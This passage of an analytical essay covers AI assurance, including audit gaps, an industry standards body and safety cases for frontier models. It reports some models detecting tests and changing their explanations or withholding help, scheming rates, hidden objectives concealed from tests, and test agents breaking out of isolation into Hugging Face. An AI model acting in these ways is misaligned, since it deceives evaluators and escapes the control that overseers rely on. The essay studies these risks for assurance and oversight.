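- To establish assurance, they test the system, fix what they find and test again until the responsible people accept the argument.
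- To maintain it, they monitor the system in use and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear.

The common claim should make it harder for two offices to both overlook a risk. However, the framework lets each programme set its own acceptable level of risk, so two programmes could accept very different detectors. Under the framework, a system is "assured" once the relevant people have enough confidence in the claim and have accepted the case for it, so a system could be assured but unsafe if they are too easily convinced. Kapusta and colleagues expect clearer requirements to speed up deployment, but they report no trial and acknowledge that practical use will need more detail.

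### The audit gap

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments increasingly expect evidence that testers can't supply. They compare 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks using a scale of access to a model. At the lowest level, an outsider can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Higher levels add documents, then internal signals, then the weights and training data. The highest level is inspection by a state with legal powers.

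For each of the 21, the audit gap is the interval from the level of access that independent evaluators can routinely get (V) up to the level that the accepted evidence requires (A). Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile assurance", even if it is true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check or the evidence doesn't support the claim.

They rate three of the 21 red, meaning that the necessary access isn't available at scale. These are the EU's high-risk articles, California's SB 53 on frontier models, and SB 1047, its vetoed predecessor. Sixteen are amber because special access arrangements could partly close the gap. Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, is partly green because most of its claims concern properties that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs. The remaining entry, a UN resolution, has no rating.

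The paper's ratings are less convincing than its argument. Eight of the amber entries, including the EU code of practice, assume only access to the model's behaviour. Evaluators already have that access, so these entries show no gap by the paper's own definition. The ratings seem to reflect what governments hope to learn rather than the evidence they accept. Seth and Sankarapu also checked only four entries against the legal texts. They write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but the act allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

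Their main argument concerns claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. If a model with a hidden objective conceals it in every test, its record is identical to that of a model without one, so a clean record is no evidence either way. Enough tests would probably catch a model whose concealment sometimes failed, but nobody knows how often concealment would fail.

Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that 18.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's outcomes were misaligned in an OpenAI test of computer use, compared with 3.4% of GPT-6 Astra's. But in another study, Astra began to detect when researchers were watching it and changed its explanations to suit them. Astra's lower rate may reflect better behaviour, but it would be stronger evidence of that if the model couldn't detect a test.

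Seth and Sankarapu want developers to supplement tests with three kinds of evidence from inside the model. The first comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal signals, for instance to detect deception. The second comes from activation patching, which replaces some of those signals to find which parts cause a behaviour. The third comes from comparing the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would reproduce all three in a sealed computing environment, against thresholds fixed in advance. The verifier would publish the result even if it failed to reproduce the evidence.

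Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If 100 answers in a million were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 but also flag about 10,000 honest answers. That could be good enough for choosing which answers to investigate, but not for certifying a model. The proposed pilot is also narrower than the argument, since it covers claims that a verifier can check on a set of examples, such as that a model refuses to help with biological weapons. A pass would strengthen the evidence for that claim but wouldn't establish that the model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap, and they consider full tests on the largest models infeasible for now.

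A behavioural audit can go wrong even when its subject is simple. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two models. They found five ways software details could produce a misleading conclusion without any sign in the reported numbers. None of their results passed all six checks they then applied. The case study is small, but it gives auditors a good reason to publish their code.

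### A standards body run by AI developers

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed the idea in July, calling for an organisation funded mostly by industry to test the most powerful systems before release. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027. As of mid-November 2026, they don't appear to have launched it.

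SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has yet explained how SAFA would enforce its standards. 李 (2026) adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the working group hasn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would share the work with CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing.

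The best argument for SAFA is that the companies have the experts, the computers and the models. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubt whether CAISI has enough expertise or money. The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled. According to 李, the White House then told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. A common standard could also make test results comparable across companies.

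The companies modeled SAFA on FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers and is also funded by the industry. But the law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its rules. SAFA would have no government overseer, and membership would be voluntary, so companies that disliked a standard could presumably leave. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, already rejects industry-wide coordination.

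Competitors have a different objection. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Standards that only a rich company can afford to meet would keep out smaller rivals and developers of open models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety concerns are sincere, but that the companies also have a commercial interest because cheaper models threaten their business. The cost of meeting the standards could therefore hurt other developers even if the standards are too weak to constrain the companies that wrote them.

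On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a broader, voluntary accord at the White House. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord doesn't specify what the auditor must test. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends this flexibility, including each company's freedom to choose its auditor, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a safety leader at OpenAI, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord is "no substitute for hard law" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026).

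An experiment on pollution suggests that audits are less reliable when companies choose their own auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Heiser similarly complains that Common Criteria laboratories compete by lowering their standards. SAFA could adopt all three measures even with industry money, as long as the company under audit didn't control the payment.

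Some governments want legal duties instead. On 10 November, Australia announced plans for a regulator that would enforce independent evaluation of frontier models and rapid reporting of incidents. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the plan has no draft law yet and doesn't define which companies it would cover. Canada, five other countries and ten companies have signed a declaration supporting independent tests and common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere among the signatories, but Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments have not signed. Cohere's signature fits Gomez's position, since he objects to who writes the rules, not to having them.

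### Whether process standards reduce failures

Software faults rarely cause fatal airliner crashes, and supporters of process standards can reasonably cite this as evidence. But airliners also have backup systems, trained pilots and investigators who study every crash, so it is hard to tell how much DO-178C contributes. The standard offers little protection against a bad requirement. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The software largely did what its requirements specified.

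The evidence for inspections is better in other fields. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported in 2012 that workplaces in California had 9.4% fewer injuries after a random safety inspection than similar workplaces that were not inspected. The inspectors worked for the state and could impose fines, so the result supports inspections backed by law more than voluntary certificates.

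There is very little evidence on whether standards and assurance guidance reduce failures in learned systems. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of failure rates with and without AMLAS, EASA's learning assurance, ISO/PAS 8800 or ISO/IEC 42001. Comparing certified and uncertified companies could also mislead, because careful companies are more likely to seek certificates. Suppose careful companies' systems fail 1% of the time and other companies' systems fail 3% of the time, whether or not they are certified. If 80% of certified companies are careful and only 20% of uncertified ones are, certified systems will fail 1.4% of the time and uncertified ones 2.6%. Certification would appear to cut failures almost in half, but the whole difference would come from which companies sought it.

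Regulators could get better evidence by phasing in a requirement across companies in random order and comparing their incident reports. This would require consistent reporting, which Australia and SAFA's founders both say they want. Until such results exist, a buyer assessing a detector's safety can learn more from its miss rate for wheelchair users at night than from its maker's certificate.

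## Safety cases for frontier AI

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of using a system for a stated purpose and in a stated setting is low enough to accept. It helps people decide whether all the evidence together is enough to put the system into use. For a detector used on the road, the miss rate for wheelchair users at night would be one piece of that evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore oil companies, carmakers and health services later adopted it. Since 2024, researchers and developers have been trying to write safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

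### A small safety case

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new language model does not materially help a novice build a certain weapon. Making the weapon involves a difficult laboratory step, which we can call S. The parts of the safety case would look like this:

| Part | What it is | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is either true or false | The model raises a novice's chance of building the weapon by at most one percentage point |
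| Context | The conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold | One version of the model, sold online with its usual tools, and users without laboratory training |
| Argument | The reasoning from premises to claim | A novice who can't complete S can't build the weapon |
| Evidence | Observations that support the premises | A trial with novices, and interviews with weapons specialists |
| Defeater | A reason why a step might fail even if its evidence is true | A supplier might sell the product of S ready-made |

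The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can build the weapon without completing S.
2. Novices who use the model complete a harmless stand-in for S at most 1% of the time.
3. The stand-in is no harder than S, and novices in the trial had everything that real users will have.

If all three are true, a novice with the model has at most a 1% chance of building the weapon, so the model can't have raised that chance by more than one percentage point.

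Writing the argument out also shows how much evidence it needs. By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that the novices' success rate is below 1% requires about 300 novices to try and all of them to fail. A trial with 50 novices would support a limit of only 6%. Showing that the trial resembles real use is even harder. A criminal may have months, while the novices had two days, and may trick the model into answering requests it normally refuses. The developer could account for such tricks by giving the novices a version that never refuses. But if the model detects that it is being tested and withholds help, the result is weak evidence about real use.

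### How doubt accumulates

Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each of the three premises. If the premises are independent, the reviewers can be 0.95³ = 85.7% confident that all three are true. Without independence, they can be sure only of

> 1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 85%.

Confidence is lowest when each premise is false in a different 5% of the possibilities. If all three are false in the same 5%, the reviewers can be 95% confident that all three are true.

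Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give both rules, multiplying confidence for independent premises and adding up doubts otherwise. The results are lower limits, because a claim may be true even if the argument for it has a false premise. They fall quickly as the argument gets longer:

| Number of premises | 95% each, independent | 95% each, guaranteed | 99% each, independent | 99% each, guaranteed |
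|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85.7% | 85% | 97.0% | 97% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 50% | 90.4% | 90% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 0% | 81.8% | 80% |

To guarantee 95% confidence in a claim with 20 premises, reviewers would need 99.75% confidence in each premise, and few claims about a language model's behaviour can be held with that much confidence.

### Assurance 2.0

The arithmetic works only if the premises together imply the claim, but in many safety cases they merely suggest it. A typical argument is that engineers have controlled every hazard on their list, so the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on the assurance of critical software, want every such step to be deductive. To meet that standard, this argument needs another claim, with its own evidence, that the list is complete. Engineers who can't yet support that claim should add it anyway, so that readers can see the evidence is missing.

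Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that discriminates between a claim and its denial. If c is the claim and e the evidence, one measure they discuss is

> [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

A confirmation measure compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. It is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Kaur's likelihood ratio for red-teaming makes the same comparison. If a red team would find nothing 95% of the time with a harmless model and 90% of the time with a dangerous one, the measure is only 0.03. Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against calculating exact values, because the comparison is useful even with rough estimates such as "low" or "high".

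Their example concerns the program that decides whether a system has passed a test. Engineers had checked that program thoroughly, but on the previous version of the system. The requirements had since changed slightly, so the earlier check provided no evidence for the new requirements.

The third demand is to search for defeaters and record them. An undercutting defeater, such as the discovery that the novices had too little time, weakens the link between evidence and claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a novice who built the weapon with the model's help. For each defeater, the engineers must explain why it doesn't apply, or change the system or the argument. A case is good enough when people have examined every doubt they found and no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write a countercase,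 an argument that the main claim is false, which is easier than writing the case because it needs only one strong defeater.

These rules make gaps easier to see, but they can't ensure that anyone thinks of the right defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby report some success in training engineers and managers with these ideas. As of 2020, they had not yet evaluated the method on significant modern systems.

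### Four kinds of argument for frontier models

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe, which they defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause the catastrophe even without safeguards.
- **Control:** it might be able to, but the measures around it would prevent this.
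- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause the catastrophe, but it will behave as people intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe.

The weapon case is an inability argument. Developers lose the option of making this kind of argument as their models improve. The alternatives are harder to support because a trustworthiness argument has to rule out the possibility that the model behaves well only during tests, and a deference argument requires a separate case for trusting the advisers.

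*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers of frontier models be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the risk is acceptable but not necessarily zero. Anthropic published sketches of possible arguments the same year. The company considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible, but wanted an argument that others could check, ideally ending in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. A full safety case could be hundreds of pages long.

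In 2024, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote a more detailed template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. A developer lists the ways a model could help attackers, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and shows that the model fails them. The argument succeeds if the list is complete and the tasks are no harder than the real attacks. The argument is no longer plausible for the most capable models, given how many flaws Anthropic's Mythos model found in Firefox.

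For a model that has a dangerous ability, Clymer and other colleagues published an example case in 2025 about safeguards against misuse. A hypothetical developer pays red teams to get past the safeguards and measures how much effort this takes. It then estimates how many would-be attackers would give up. In a much simplified form, the calculation is

> extra successful attacks = people who try × added chance of success × share who get past the safeguards.

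Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt an attack, that the model without safeguards would raise each person's chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, and that 10% of them get past the safeguards. The model then causes an average of 0.9 extra successful attacks a year, compared with 9 without safeguards. If someone publishes a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone, the rate rises to 9 a year, or about one every six weeks, and the developer can use that rate to judge how urgent the repair is.

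The example connects a red team's results to the harm people care about, which an attack success rate alone doesn't do. But I invented the numbers, and a real developer would struggle to find better estimates of the number of attackers or their chance of success. A tenfold error in either changes the answer tenfold, however carefully the red team worked.

### What safety engineers think is missing

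Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the method. Clymer and Buhl both justify using safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record doesn't support AI safety cases that leave out what those industries do.

One criticism of safety cases for frontier models is that they concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing a system and update it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't fail in tests. For a language model, those decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning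 people can't read.

Feakins and colleagues also find technical faults. The cyber template places evidence directly below the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. They also find that definitions of catastrophe create odd boundaries, and ask whether a model's pursuit of the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once it causes billions of dollars in damage.

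One recommendation is for developers to follow the procedure that safety engineers already use. The developer identifies hazards, removes those it can, reduces the rest, and records who accepts the remaining risk. British regulators generally require the remaining risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that a company must keep reducing it until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. For a model's knowledge of weapons, the developer might first remove relevant material from the training data, then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and then train it further on requests that still get through. Each measure can introduce new risks that someone must also accept. For instance, training on human preferences can make a model more sycophantic.

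The criticism of deployment-only cases is persuasive, but the replacement that Feakins and colleagues sketch has a gap. Its main claim is that a frontier system doesn't lead to catastrophe, but it examines only two hazards, weapons knowledge and a model that hides its real aims. Controlling these doesn't establish the claim unless there are no other hazards. By the standard of Assurance 2.0, the argument needs a claim that the list is complete. They present the case as an illustration, so the gap limits the example but doesn't refute the approach.

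OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that extra training cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This reduction is useful, but a rate of 0.5% would still mean 5,000 cases of scheming in a million similar situations.

Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, but the critique itself includes two points in their defence. Clymer and colleagues chose to focus on deployment and noted that developers could adapt their framework to training decisions. Buhl and colleagues discuss steps throughout a system's life, though briefly. OpenAI's recent work on training runs, described below, also addresses part of the criticism.

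### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes the closest thing to a public safety case for frontier models. Its 2025 pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible".

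In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made regular reports company policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the reports appear every three to six months and cover threats, evidence, countermeasures and past decisions. He notes that Anthropic promised only to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive outside review.

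The part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models, whose aims differ from what people intend, rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use unnoticed. Others are that known misalignment will do little harm and that safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe if misalignment appears only in certain situations. Anthropic also claims that its list of threats is sufficient, which is the kind of completeness claim Bloomfield and Rushby want.

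Another claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, but which nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it in four ways:

| Source of evidence | Anthropic's conclusion about such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
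| Tests of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

Experience with earlier models is relevant only if the new models don't differ in ways that matter, a weakness it shares with Bloomfield and Rushby's outdated test program. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the report's limitations. It also acknowledges that its models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from the alignment tests.

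In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. METR was more critical of Anthropic's February argument that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low, concluding in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. This finding means that a reader couldn't rely on the report to show that the risk was low, not that the risk was high.

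In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with the August report that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The reviewers had seen a private version of the report and other confidential data. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

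In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's reason is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders can examine that material and publish their conclusions. Readers then have to trust the reviewers, but this is better than trusting the company alone.

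### Combining different kinds of evidence

Each of the four sources in the table supports the same conclusion on its own, so adding a source can reduce doubt, whereas adding a premise that must also be true can increase it. The reduction is smaller if the sources could all be wrong for the same reason.

Passing several safety checks is stronger evidence that a model is safe if the checks are independent. Suppose reviewers start with a 20% probability that a model has a hidden, harmful aim, and then run four checks. A good model passes every check, while a bad one passes each with a probability of 25%. If the checks are independent, a bad model passes all four with a probability of 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%, and four passes lower the probability of a hidden aim to about 0.1%. But if any bad model that can fool one check can fool all of them, a bad model passes all four 25% of the time, and four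 passes lower the probability of a hidden aim only to about 5.9%.

Bayesian networks can represent such dependencies. They are diagrams that show which facts influence which others, with a probability for each combination. These probabilities are hard to find. If four checks may depend on one another in any way, reviewers need 15 numbers for a good model and 15 for a bad one. Bloomfield and Rushby write that experts can seldom supply full distributions of this kind credibly, though trying a range of values can reveal which assumptions matter most.

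Bloomfield and Rushby cite Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in a safety case and got implausible results from all of them by changing the proposers' own examples. Five of the proposals used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster-Shafer theory or a similar theory of evidence, and two used other methods. In response, Bloomfield and Rushby use Bayesian networks only within single steps of an argument and judge separately whether the reasoning is valid.

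Stephen Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyber inability argument in 2025. They found it hard to quantify their confidence, but trying to do so helped them improve the case. They also had a panel of language models estimate the probabilities, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate.

A proof and a test can sometimes be combined more simply. If a proof rules out failure whenever its assumptions hold, then

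> P(failure) = P(assumptions false) × P(failure if they are false).

Suppose engineers are 99% confident in the proof's assumptions, and tests justify a failure rate of at most 0.1% even if those assumptions are false. The probability of failure on one use is then at most 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000. Neither the proof nor the tests could support this figure alone. But the calculation helps little against an attacker, who would look for the inputs that fail when an assumption is false.

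### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's reports and tests once focused on models that were nearly ready for release. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines don't cover deployment.

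The documentation has to support three claims: that training doesn't reward bad behaviour, that the model can't reach systems it isn't supposed to, and that people will notice in time if something goes wrong. Evidence for the first claim includes reviews of the training tasks, corrections to the programs that grade answers, and measurements of how often the model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI wants red teams to test the second claim by using versions of the model from the training run to look for ways around the access restrictions.

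卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a review procedure that resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase. A member of another team writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. Several senior leaders, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run.

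Mowshowitz thinks that fully implementing the guidelines would be far better than current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of risks that may be incomplete. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, which is sensible because all the leaders named in the guidelines work for a company that benefits from finishing the run.

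In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave. As the model gains access to more people and systems, the safety case has to depend more on the model's own good behaviour.

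OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a complete safety case, so outsiders can't yet judge the arguments themselves. It did sign agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. As Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo Research will examine these claims:

- Training did not encourage the model to work against its developers.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
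- The model has not attempted it during use inside the company.
- People could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that their access falls short of what chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

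OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a similar duty for the whole industry. Each time a model was about to pass a set level of ability, the company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

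### When a premise turns out to be false

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing and believed were isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Any argument that the tests were harmless because the agents couldn't reach outside systems had a false premise, which gave OpenAI a reason to ask for better arguments. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone.

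Adding layers of protection helps, but it is easy to overestimate how much. Suppose agents attempt an outside attack in 10% of runs, and ordinary activity would expose a gap in their isolation in 1% of runs. Multiplying these rates gives an attack in 0.1% of runs, but only if the two events are independent. They are not, because an agent attempting an attack will look for gaps. If it finds one in 30% of attempts, there will be an attack in 3% of runs, 30 times as many.

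According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic also discovered that it had left its filters for biological weapons switched off for contractors for 11 months. It disclosed this in its August report and downgraded its February verdict. A written safety case makes such a correction easier, because people can see which conclusions relied on the filters. It didn't prevent the mistake, because someone still had to check that the filters were on.

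### Paper exercises, bias and results

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that it had become a paper exercise. The engineers assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, and they missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. They also left about 40% of the hazards open.

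AI developers could make the same mistake by reasoning that a new model is safe because earlier ones have caused no catastrophe. Supporters of safety cases reply that the Nimrod safety case was done badly, and that a proper search would have found the danger. That is true, but a company under pressure to release a model has similar reasons to do the work badly. Haddon-Cave suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would focus on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues recommend having both. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But rejecting them as a replacement is a weak reason not to use them as a supplement, and OpenAI's dissents already serve much the same purpose.

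Another objection is confirmation bias, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports this. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made this criticism of safety cases in 2011. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases are bad for a developer's thinking and that the effort should go into collecting evidence. The usual remedies are countercases, dissents and outside reviews. METR's verdict on the February report suggests that outside review can work, since the reviewers publicly rejected an argument that the company had found good enough to publish. An employee who writes a dissent is less independent than an outside reviewer.

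There is also little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Britain has required them for offshore oil installations since 1992, following the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in 1988. It has had no offshore disaster on that scale since, but the industry also changed its equipment, training and inspections, so nobody can say how much the safety cases contributed. Frontier AI has an even shorter record, and comparing catastrophe rates would mean waiting for the events that safety cases are meant to prevent.

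Developers could collect more modest evidence sooner. They could publish how often a safety case led them to change or stop a training run. They could also record their confidence in each premise and check later how many were false. If a company gave 100 premises 95% confidence each, about five should be false. If 20 are, reviewers should trust the company's other estimates less.
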